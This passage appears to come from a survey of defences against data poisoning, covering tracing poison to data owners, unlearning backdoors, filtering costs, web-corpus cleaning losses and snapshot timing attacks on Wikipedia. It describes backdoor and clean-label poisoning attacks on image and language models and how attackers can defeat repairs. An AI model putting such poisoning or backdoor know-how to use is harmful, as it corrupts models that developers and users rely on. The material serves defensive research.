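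This reasoning can fail when poisoned data is duplicated. If two suppliers sent the same poisoned photographs, removing the effect of one supplier's data leaves the backdoor in place, so both suppliers look innocent. Rose and colleagues show that even exact removal can fail this way in an idealised setting. They add that approximate removal differs from exact removal in ways an attacker can exploit.

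Their own method, UTrace, compares directions instead. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals. When a wrong answer turns up, UTrace computes how training on that input with the wrong label would have changed each saved model, and compares this with the change that each training example z would have caused:

score(z) = Σₜ ηₜ × cos(change from z, change towards the wrong answer).

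The sum runs over the saved models, ηₜ is the training step size at each one, and the cosine is 1 when the two changes have the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. An example's score does not fall when the data contains a copy of it. UTrace is meant for organisations that train a model together without sharing their data, so it traces poisoning to data owners rather than single examples. It averages each owner's highest scores, 32 of them in the image tests, because an average over all of an owner's data would hide a few poisoned images.

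Rose and colleagues tested UTrace on CIFAR-10 with ten owners, of whom one to four were guilty. They set the threshold for blame to give a 0.1% rate of false accusations when the model's mistake had nothing to do with poison. The table shows the share of guilty owners blamed by UTrace and by a score based on approximate removal.

| Attack | UTrace, one guilty | UTrace, four guilty | Removal score, one guilty | Removal score, four guilty |
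|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, a backdoor with wrong labels | 99.8% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong labels on one natural subgroup | 72% | 24% | 92% | 2% |
| Gradient matching, clean-label | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent, a clean-label backdoor | 35% | 0.2% | 79% | 9% |

UTrace wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of innocent owners in these tests, compared with up to 2.5% for the removal score on BadNets. When attackers added random wrong labels to the BadNets poison to disrupt the removal score, it found 22% of guilty owners with one attacker and none with four, while UTrace still found more than 95%.

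Both methods often failed on clean-label attacks, but UTrace's ranking of data owners was more useful than its threshold for identifying the guilty ones. Under gradient matching, the owner with the highest score had supplied poisoned data in every test, even when no score passed the threshold. Engineers could therefore use the ranking to decide whose data to inspect first, even without enough evidence to accuse anyone.

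The low rate of false blame can still produce many false accusations if engineers trace every mistake. If each of ten innocent owners has a 0.1% chance of being blamed each time a mistake is traced, tracing 800 ordinary mistakes would lead to about eight false accusations. A dishonest user could also submit a false report to frame a competitor, though Rose and colleagues assume this does not happen.

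Tracing poison to an owner can also lead to over-filtering. Suppose 1% of the data is poisoned and all of it came from one of ten equal owners. If the developer drops everything from that owner, the clean removal rate is about 9% and the removal precision is 10%. It would be better to inspect that owner's photographs one by one, but UTrace's privacy rules are meant to prevent that.

Tracing also requires preparation, since the developer must save the models and a compressed record of each example's effect before anything goes wrong. With these records, UTrace can complete one trace in 44 seconds to about four minutes on a fast local network, including the time for the encryption that keeps the data private.

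### Removing the effect of known poison

Once engineers have found the poisoned data, the simplest repair is to delete it and retrain the model from scratch. This is expensive for a large model, so researchers have developed machine unlearning, which changes a trained model to remove the effect of chosen examples. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes the ideal result as equivalent to a model that never trained on those examples. Much of this research began with privacy law, which can entitle people to have their data removed.

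*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods under favourable conditions. Each method received the complete list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the compute used for the original training. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10 after an indiscriminate attack with either 750 or 1,250 poisoned images.

| Repair | 750 poisoned | 1,250 poisoned |
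|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 69.6% |
| Retraining without the poison | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Further training on the clean data | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which moves the model away from its old answers on the poison | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Further training of the last layers only | 71.2% | 63.8% |
| Training the last layers again from scratch | 49.9% | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent, which reverses training steps on the poison | 10% | 10% |

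Further training on clean data recovered most of the lost accuracy, but three of the methods left the model less accurate than the poison had. Gradient ascent reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing. Training on clean data usually failed to remove targeted poison, even though the model's ordinary accuracy stayed high. Some methods that worked for images failed for GPT-2, a small language model. None of the eight methods matched retraining across the attacks.

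Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they support with tests on simpler models. Poison shifts a model further than the same number of clean examples would, so undoing the shift takes more steps than the budget allows. The shift is also almost at right angles to the changes that clean data produce, so further training on clean data does little to reverse it.

*MUBox* (2025), a later comparison of unlearning methods, also assumes that the developer has identified the poison. It again finds that success depends on the attack's type and setting. When the number of images with wrong labels rose from 2,500 to 5,000, one method no longer maintained the model's accuracy. A method that pushes many of the model's internal numbers to zero gave the best balance between maintaining accuracy and removing the poison's effects.

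An attacker can also increase the computation needed for repair. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, in *Hard to Forget*, studied certified unlearning, which guarantees a close approximation to retraining and falls back on full retraining when its estimated error becomes too large. According to *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024), removing the poison used in their attack increases this error. The developer then has to retrain more often and loses the computational saving that unlearning was meant to provide.

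The last step is to check the repair, and a poor check can mislead. A common test is whether the model still has a suspiciously low loss on the deleted examples, and most of the eight methods did well on it. Pawelczyk and colleagues then used a more sensitive test. Before training, they had added known patterns of random noise to some of the images, which hardly affects accuracy. After the repair, they looked for traces of these patterns in the model's responses and found them with every method.

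The street-sign company's engineers know the trigger from the driver's report, so they can now run a more direct test by putting the sticker on many pictures of stop signs and counting the wrong answers.

### When engineers find only part of the poison

Engineers will seldom have a complete list of the poisoned data. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when engineers have identified only a random fraction of it. They poisoned 500 CIFAR-10 images, 1% of the data, to plant a backdoor. Retraining without the identified images did not weaken the backdoor at all until at least 80% of the poison had been identified, because the remaining hundred or so images were enough to plant it again.

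A developer in this position could retrain the model from scratch and get the same backdoor back. Goel and colleagues reject retraining as the standard for other methods because a method that matched it perfectly would also keep the backdoor. Retraining is the right standard for privacy, where the developer knows exactly which examples to remove.

They found one partial exception, selective synaptic dampening (SSD). It calculates how much each of the model's parameters matters for the identified poison relative to the rest of the data, and shrinks those with unusually high ratios. SSD removed the backdoor when only 10% of the poison, 50 images, had been found. But it lowered accuracy on unaffected images by 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100, larger drops than most filters caused in the earlier experiments.

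The same method failed completely on a different fault, in which half of all cat pictures were labelled "dog" and half of all dog pictures "cat". Goel and colleagues think a backdoor depends on a few internal numbers that link the trigger to the wrong class, whereas confusion between two classes depends on many. Consistent with this, the most extreme ratios reached about 800 for the backdoor but stayed below 200 for the confused labels. Retraining did help with the confused labels, and it helped steadily more as the researchers identified more of them. A developer who finds some bad labels therefore needs to know what kind of fault they belong to before choosing a repair.

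In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) made SSD less sensitive to outliers. In their tests, the average loss of accuracy fell from 5.68 points with SSD to 1.41 with the modified version, and protection also improved.

These results depend on the identified poison being typical of the rest. Goel and colleagues suggest carefully inspecting a random sample of the training data, which would produce a typical set. To find 10% of 500 poisoned images among 50,000, a team would have to inspect about 5,000 images, which would take 83 hours at a minute each. Finding 80% would take about 670 hours. Both figures are too low if inspectors miss some of the poisoned images they see, as they probably would with clean-label poison. Tracing requires much less inspection, but it tends to find the examples that most resemble the reported fault, and these may not be typical.

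### Comparing the costs

| Defence | Accuracy lost | Computing | Knowledge required | Harm before it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated poison | 0.5 to 3.3 points in two tests | Up to five times ordinary training | The kind of attack to simulate | None, if it works |
| Differential privacy | 22 points at the strongest setting | About the same as ordinary training | None about the form of the poison | None, if it works |
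| Voting | Depends on how much data each model gets, with rare examples most at risk | About one training run, but every answer needs all the models | A limit on the number of poisoned examples | None within the limit |
| Patching | Less variable than with deletion | Many rounds of training, practical for small models | Which features could carry a trigger | None, if it works |
| Tracing and retraining | Little, if the trace is accurate | A full training run | Most of the poison | Everything until the new model is in use |
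| Tracing and unlearning | From about two points below retraining to total failure | 10% of a training run or less | All of the poison, or a typical sample for SSD | Everything until the repair is in use |

Retraining after an accurate trace comes closest to avoiding the drawbacks of filtering, because it removes few harmless examples and doesn't change the training method. But it depends on finding most of the poison, and tracing was least reliable on the clean-label attacks that filters are also most likely to miss. The sign classifier's first visible fault could be a crash, so training it with simulated poison may be the better choice, despite a small loss of accuracy.

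The company can shift between proactive and reactive defences over time. Every photograph that its engineers confirm as poisoned can help to train the next filter, as the SAGE filter showed with only two confirmed images. The engineers can also use the sticker to decide what kind of patch to simulate, a choice that made the difference between a success rate of 66% and one of 26% in the logo test. But they should confirm each photograph before training a filter on it. If the trace has wrongly flagged harmless pictures of a rare sign, a filter trained on them will discard later harmless pictures of that sign.

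## Measurements of data loss, processing cost and delay in working pipelines

A defence can leave a model accurate and still reduce throughput too much. Throughput has three parts: the share of incoming data that the defence keeps, the computing and human review that each example needs, and the delay before the developer can use the data or correct a fault. The public evidence is best on data loss, more limited on processing cost and very limited on delay.

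### How the three parts combine

For a pipeline that runs steadily,

usable examples by day T = s × r × (T − d),

where r is the number of examples it processes per day, s is the share that survives, and d is the number of days between an example's arrival and its release.

Suppose the street-sign company receives 500 photographs a day and has 20 days to build its dataset. With no checks, it would have 10,000. Its filter removes 5.85% of them, as before, which leaves 9,415. If the company also holds every photograph for two days so that other volunteers can report problems, it has 0.9415 × 500 × 18, or about 8,470, on day 20. If one person also has to look at every photograph and can get through 300 a day, r falls to 300 and the total to about 5,080.

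The photographs on hold will arrive two days late, and the ones the filter discarded are lost permanently. The review queue grows by 200 photographs a day, so after 20 days 4,000 are waiting, which is more than 13 days' work. The company can hire a second reviewer to clear the queue, but it can't replace a discarded photograph that was the only one of a rare sign.

### Pictures that no longer match their fingerprints

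Many large image collections are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. Anyone who gains control of an address after the list is published can replace the picture there. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) proposes an integrity check to detect this. The maintainer of the list stores a cryptographic hash of each original picture, which is a short fingerprint computed from the file. Developers compute the hash of each file they download and discard the file if the two hashes differ. This catches any replaced picture, provided the maintainer recorded the hash before the attack.

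The check also rejects harmless changes, because a website that crops, resizes or re-encodes a picture changes its fingerprint. Carlini and colleagues measured this loss on CC3M, one of the collections in TraceGuard's tests, by comparing the original files from 2018 with copies downloaded from the same addresses in 2023. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the original fingerprint. The check would discard 62% of the pictures still available and leave a third of the original collection.

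Tramèr, who co-wrote the paper, told IEEE Spectrum that in some datasets about half of the images no longer match once the index is a year old, often for innocent reasons such as a website redesign. A developer who downloads the images while the index is new should lose far fewer than one who uses an old index.

A perceptual hash, which gives similar-looking pictures similar fingerprints, would keep more of the data. But Carlini and colleagues reject it as a defence because an attacker can alter a poisoned picture until its fingerprint matches. Distributing one stored copy of every picture would avoid the mismatches, but they consider this unrealistic for cost, privacy and legal reasons.

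Six large collections, including CC3M, had added fingerprints by the time Carlini and colleagues published their paper, and the researchers built an optional check into the most widely used download tool. Fingerprints protect only developers who check them. Two collections of faces already had fingerprints, but the researchers found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each collection could verify them.

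### What cleaning removes from web text

Text pipelines discard far more than 62%, mostly for reasons unrelated to poisoning. The best-documented older case is C4, which supplied the clean data in the toxicity experiment by Li and colleagues. Its makers started with an April 2019 snapshot of the web. They removed very short pages, placeholder text and lines without final punctuation, then every page containing any word on a blocklist. The list was originally used to keep offensive words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions.

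Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, audited the result by rebuilding the collection with and without these steps.

| Version | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages before cleaning | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| After every filter except the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
| Final C4 | 365 million | 156 billion |

The blocklist removed 7.6% of the documents that reached it, but 21% of the tokens. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the rest about 430, presumably because a longer document is more likely to contain a listed word. The share of documents removed can therefore greatly understate how much text a filter discards.

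To find out what the blocklist had removed, Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the discarded documents into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law or politics. The grouping is too coarse to give an exact error rate, but it suggests that most of the removed documents were not the kind the blocklist was meant to remove. The blocklist was especially likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientation. Among the removed documents that the researchers checked by hand, 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual.

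Dodge and colleagues also used a statistical model to classify each document by the variety of English it most resembled. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The model was trained on tweets, so it may be less reliable on web pages, but misclassification alone is unlikely to explain the sevenfold difference between African American and White-aligned English. In TraceGuard's poison-free mixture, too, the overall rate was moderate but the rate for one source was very high. Dodge and colleagues recommend against blocklists of this kind. They expect models trained on data filtered this way to do poorly on text from and about the affected groups, although they did not train models to test this.

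Later pipelines were at least as selective. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes one that discarded about half of all web documents because they were not in English. Quality filtering and the removal of duplicates then each roughly halved what remained, leaving about one document in eight. A check that costs one cent per incoming document therefore costs about eight cents per usable document if it runs before the other filters. For this reason, the RefinedWeb pipeline starts with the step that needs the least computing, which rejects pages by web address alone, partly using a blocklist of 4.6 million domains.

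Blocking whole sites takes little computation but is imprecise. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a pipeline that drops a whole site if more than a small share of its pages contain forbidden expressions or the name of a dating site. The developers set these thresholds by hand and chose to favour recall over precision. They acknowledge that their list contains "a lot of non-harmful websites". The final corpus still had 173 million pages, so volume was not a problem, but that figure does not show which subjects or communities the blocked sites covered.

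More recent figures are scarce. O'Brien and colleagues published the removal rates of their biology filters in 2025, but they designed those filters to remove a known subject rather than poisoned data. Developers of the leading commercial models do not appear to publish how much data their poisoning filters remove, let alone a breakdown by source, language or subject. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether those filters discard 0.1% or 10% of the harmless data.

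### Why a removal count is not an error count

Even the developer cannot count its filter's mistakes. Let q be the share of all examples that the filter removes. With the poisoned share p, the poison recall r and the clean removal rate f from earlier,

q = pr + (1 − p)f.

The developer observes q, but the equation has three unknowns. The street-sign company's 5.85% fits very different situations:

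| Poisoned share | Poison recall | Clean removal rate | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 5.85% | 5.85% |
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 5.85% |
| 5.85% | 100% | 0% | 5.85% |

The share of removals that were mistakes ranges from all of them in the first row to none in the last. The same problem arises with the changed pictures in CC3M. Website redesigns probably explain nearly all of the 1.8 million mismatches, but nobody knows how many of the new files are malicious.

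An outside limit on the amount of poison helps. Because recall cannot exceed 100%,

f ≥ (q − p) / (1 − p).

If the company has good reason to believe at most 1% of its photographs are poisoned, at least 485 of the 585 removals were mistakes, and the clean removal rate is at least 4.9%. But the company cannot get that 1% limit from the filter, and an attacker may exceed it.

The company can also run the filter on photographs its own staff took and count how many it removes. This estimates f directly for photographs like those, but volunteers' pictures are probably more varied, so f may be higher for them. Checking a sample of the discarded photographs by hand would reveal obvious mistakes, but it would not show which ones are clean-label poisons, since those look normal to an inspector.

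### Computing per example

The most direct way to judge a training example is to train a model with and without it and compare the accuracy. Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence for spam filters, called Reject On Negative Impact, that does this and discards examples that make the model less accurate. As *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* points out, it requires a separate training run for every example. If each run takes time proportional to the size of the dataset, filtering ten times the data takes a hundred times as long.

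In the robust-training tests by Geiping and colleagues, one ordinary training run on CIFAR-10 took 17 minutes. At that speed, testing each of the 50,000 images with one run would take about 590 days. Each image would also need many runs, because one image may change accuracy by 0.01 percentage points or less. Feldman and Zhang saw random variation of 0.3 points on CIFAR-100, and averaging that down to 0.01 points would take about 900 runs per image. A defender can shorten the runs by training on small samples, but would still need at least one run per example, and the test would not detect backdoors.

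The method in *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* needs two training runs per round instead of one per example. It trains a model on all the data, computes the probability the model gives each example's label, discards the examples whose labels are very improbable and trains again. It can repeat this until the results settle. The tests used datasets of 100 to 300 training examples, so they do not show how many rounds a large dataset would need. The method may also discard rare examples that are correctly labelled. It stops training early so that the model does not memorise odd examples, and Feldman's theory implies that a model which has not memorised a rare example will often give its correct label a low probability.

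Filters that compare examples without retraining are much faster.

| Method | Growth with the number of examples, n | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Reject On Negative Impact | n training runs, so roughly n² | About 590 days for 50,000 images (estimate) |
| SAGE | Roughly n | 4 minutes for 50,000 images, after 30 minutes of preparation |
| TraceGuard | n log n, plus encoding and the search for neighbours | Between three and four hours for 591,753 image-text pairs |

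*SAGE* was timed on a server with one graphics processor. The 30 minutes were spent training the image-comparison network, which the defender can reuse on other datasets. At the same speed, processing 200 million images would take about 11 days.

This leaves out the work of finding the two poisoned images that the filter needs as examples. If 1% of the data is poisoned, inspectors have to look at about 200 images on average to find two. If they miss 86% of the poisoned images they see, as the annotators cited in *SAGE* did with subtle alterations, they have to look at about 1,430. At a minute each, this takes about 24 hours of human work for a filter that then runs in four minutes. SAGE still requires less inspection than defences that need a large trusted set. De-Pois, for example, assumes by default that somebody has verified 20% of the training data, which would be 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

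TraceGuard compares each pair in the data with its neighbours. The time for an exact neighbour search grows with the square of the number of pairs, so the filter switches to an approximate search above 30,000 pairs. *TraceGuard* reports times for collections of 512 to 591,753 pairs. On the largest collection, encoding the data and computing the first scores took 79 to 107 minutes, and choosing what to remove took another 111 to 128 minutes. The time for the first stage grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of pairs, and the time for the second grew more slowly. These times are for separate components, not a complete run.

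If total processing time grew in proportion to the data, 200 million pairs would take 45 to 55 days, although the largest collection tested was less than 1/300 of that size. A developer could divide the work among many machines, but the test on mixed sources showed that filtering each portion separately would change the results.

### Asking a language model to judge every document

A developer could also pay for a language model to read each document and decide whether it looks poisoned. The cost is

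(number of documents) × (tokens per document) × (price per token).

The illustrative corpus from earlier, with 200 million documents of 1,300 tokens each, has 260 billion tokens. Prices differ widely between models and change often, so round figures are more useful here than one provider's price list:

| Price per million tokens read | Cost of reading the corpus once |
|---|---|
| $0.10 | $26,000 |
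| $1 | $260,000 |
| $10 | $2.6 million |

Repeating 200 tokens of instructions with every document would add about 15%, and written explanations would add more. Even the highest figure is small compared with the cost of human review, since one person spending a minute on each document would need more than 1,600 working years.

The developer could save compute by running a simple filter first and having the model judge only the flagged documents. C4's blocklist flagged 7.6% of the documents, but these held 21% of the tokens, so judging them would take about a fifth of the compute needed to judge everything. The model could restore many harmless documents that the filter had flagged, but it could not find poison that the filter had missed, because it would never read those documents.

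### Measured energy use

Few researchers measure how much electricity defences use. Losada and colleagues measured it for their partition-and-vote defence. Their work is about mobile phone networks, but they ran the tests on desktop computers with CIFAR-10.

They first tested how many parts to use. With 15, accuracy stayed at about 80%, and the attack caused fewer than 1% of the targeted errors as long as no more than 15% of the data was poisoned. With 500, accuracy fell to about 50%. Going from 15 parts to 500 increased energy use by more than 200 watt-hours, or just over 10%, which implies a total of roughly two kilowatt-hours with 15. That is a modest increase for 33 times as many models, though each was trained on less data. The amount of poison made no clear difference to energy use, as expected, because the method treats all examples alike.

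Losada and colleagues give no energy figure for training without the defence, so their measurements show how much energy extra parts add but not how much the defence itself adds. For a phone network, the loss of accuracy and the time needed to query every model may matter more than the electricity. They note that network controllers have to respond within strict time limits and that few defences are fast enough. They also warn that an attacker could recognise a defence by its pattern of energy use and choose another method.

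### Holding data until someone has checked it

A waiting period can protect data without discarding any. The best evidence comes from Wikipedia, where volunteers undo bad edits. Developers usually train on snapshots instead of the live pages, and the English edition makes one on the 1st and 20th of each month. A malicious edit that is on a page when it is copied stays in the snapshot, even if an editor removes it from the live page minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimate that a well-timed attacker could have altered 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot. This estimate ignores other protections, such as limits on how fast one account can edit.

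In 18 months of Wikipedia's edit history, about half of the reversions came within five minutes and 90% within a day. If Wikipedia held each snapshot for a day and applied the corrections that trusted moderators made in that time, the share of vandalism that survives would fall from 50% to 10%. Snapshots appear twice a month, so a one-day delay is small.

Copying the articles in random order would help without a waiting period. If the copying takes 24 hours and a bad edit lasts 2.5 hours on average, the chance that the page is copied while the edit is in place is 2.5/24, or about 10%. This protection weakens if attackers keep restoring the edit from new accounts.

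Both estimates are probably too favourable because they leave out malicious edits that nobody noticed, which have no reversion time. Carlini and colleagues also expect slower corrections on quiet articles and in languages with few moderators. Of the 35 other language editions they analysed, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, mainly because the timing of their snapshots was easier to predict. A fixed one-day wait would protect a busy English article better than an obscure article in a small language, where the developer also has less text to replace a bad page.

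Public figures for commercial review teams are harder to find. Developers do not appear to publish how long flagged training examples wait for a reviewer. Queueing theory does at least show how such waits behave. If examples arrive at random and the time to review one also varies at random, then

average wait = (average review time) × u / (1 − u),

where u is the share of the reviewer's time that the work fills. With one-minute reviews, the average wait is nine minutes when u is 90% and 99 minutes when u is 99%. A filter that flags only a tenth more examples can thus make the wait eleven times as long. At 100% the queue grows without limit. The clean removal rate therefore matters even if reviewers rescue every harmless example.

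### Delay in a service under repeated attack

A spam filter that learns from its users cannot wait long for new data, because spam changes daily. Attackers have repeatedly tried to skew the filter in Google's Gmail. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) writes that model skewing was the most common form of poisoning he and his colleagues observed. In model skewing, attackers pollute the training data to shift the boundary between what the classifier accepts and what it rejects. False reports that spam is legitimate could have this effect on a filter that learns from user reports.

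The case shows that attackers do poison live services, and their repeated attempts give a defender the many rounds that the theory of reactive security requires. Measuring how well the response works would require records of when each attempt began, when someone noticed it and when a corrected filter was in use. It would also require a count of the honest reports that the service ignored as a precaution, since users who disagree with the filter for good reasons can resemble attackers. Google does not appear to have published such records for Gmail.

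Teams need dates for each stage of a response to tell which stage is worth speeding up. The street-sign company's fault went unreported for three months, until a driver noticed it. If tracing then took two days, retraining five and testing three, the faulty model was in use for about 100 days. Halving the retraining time would save two and a half days, while a monthly test drive past signs with stickers and other unusual marks might have saved two months.
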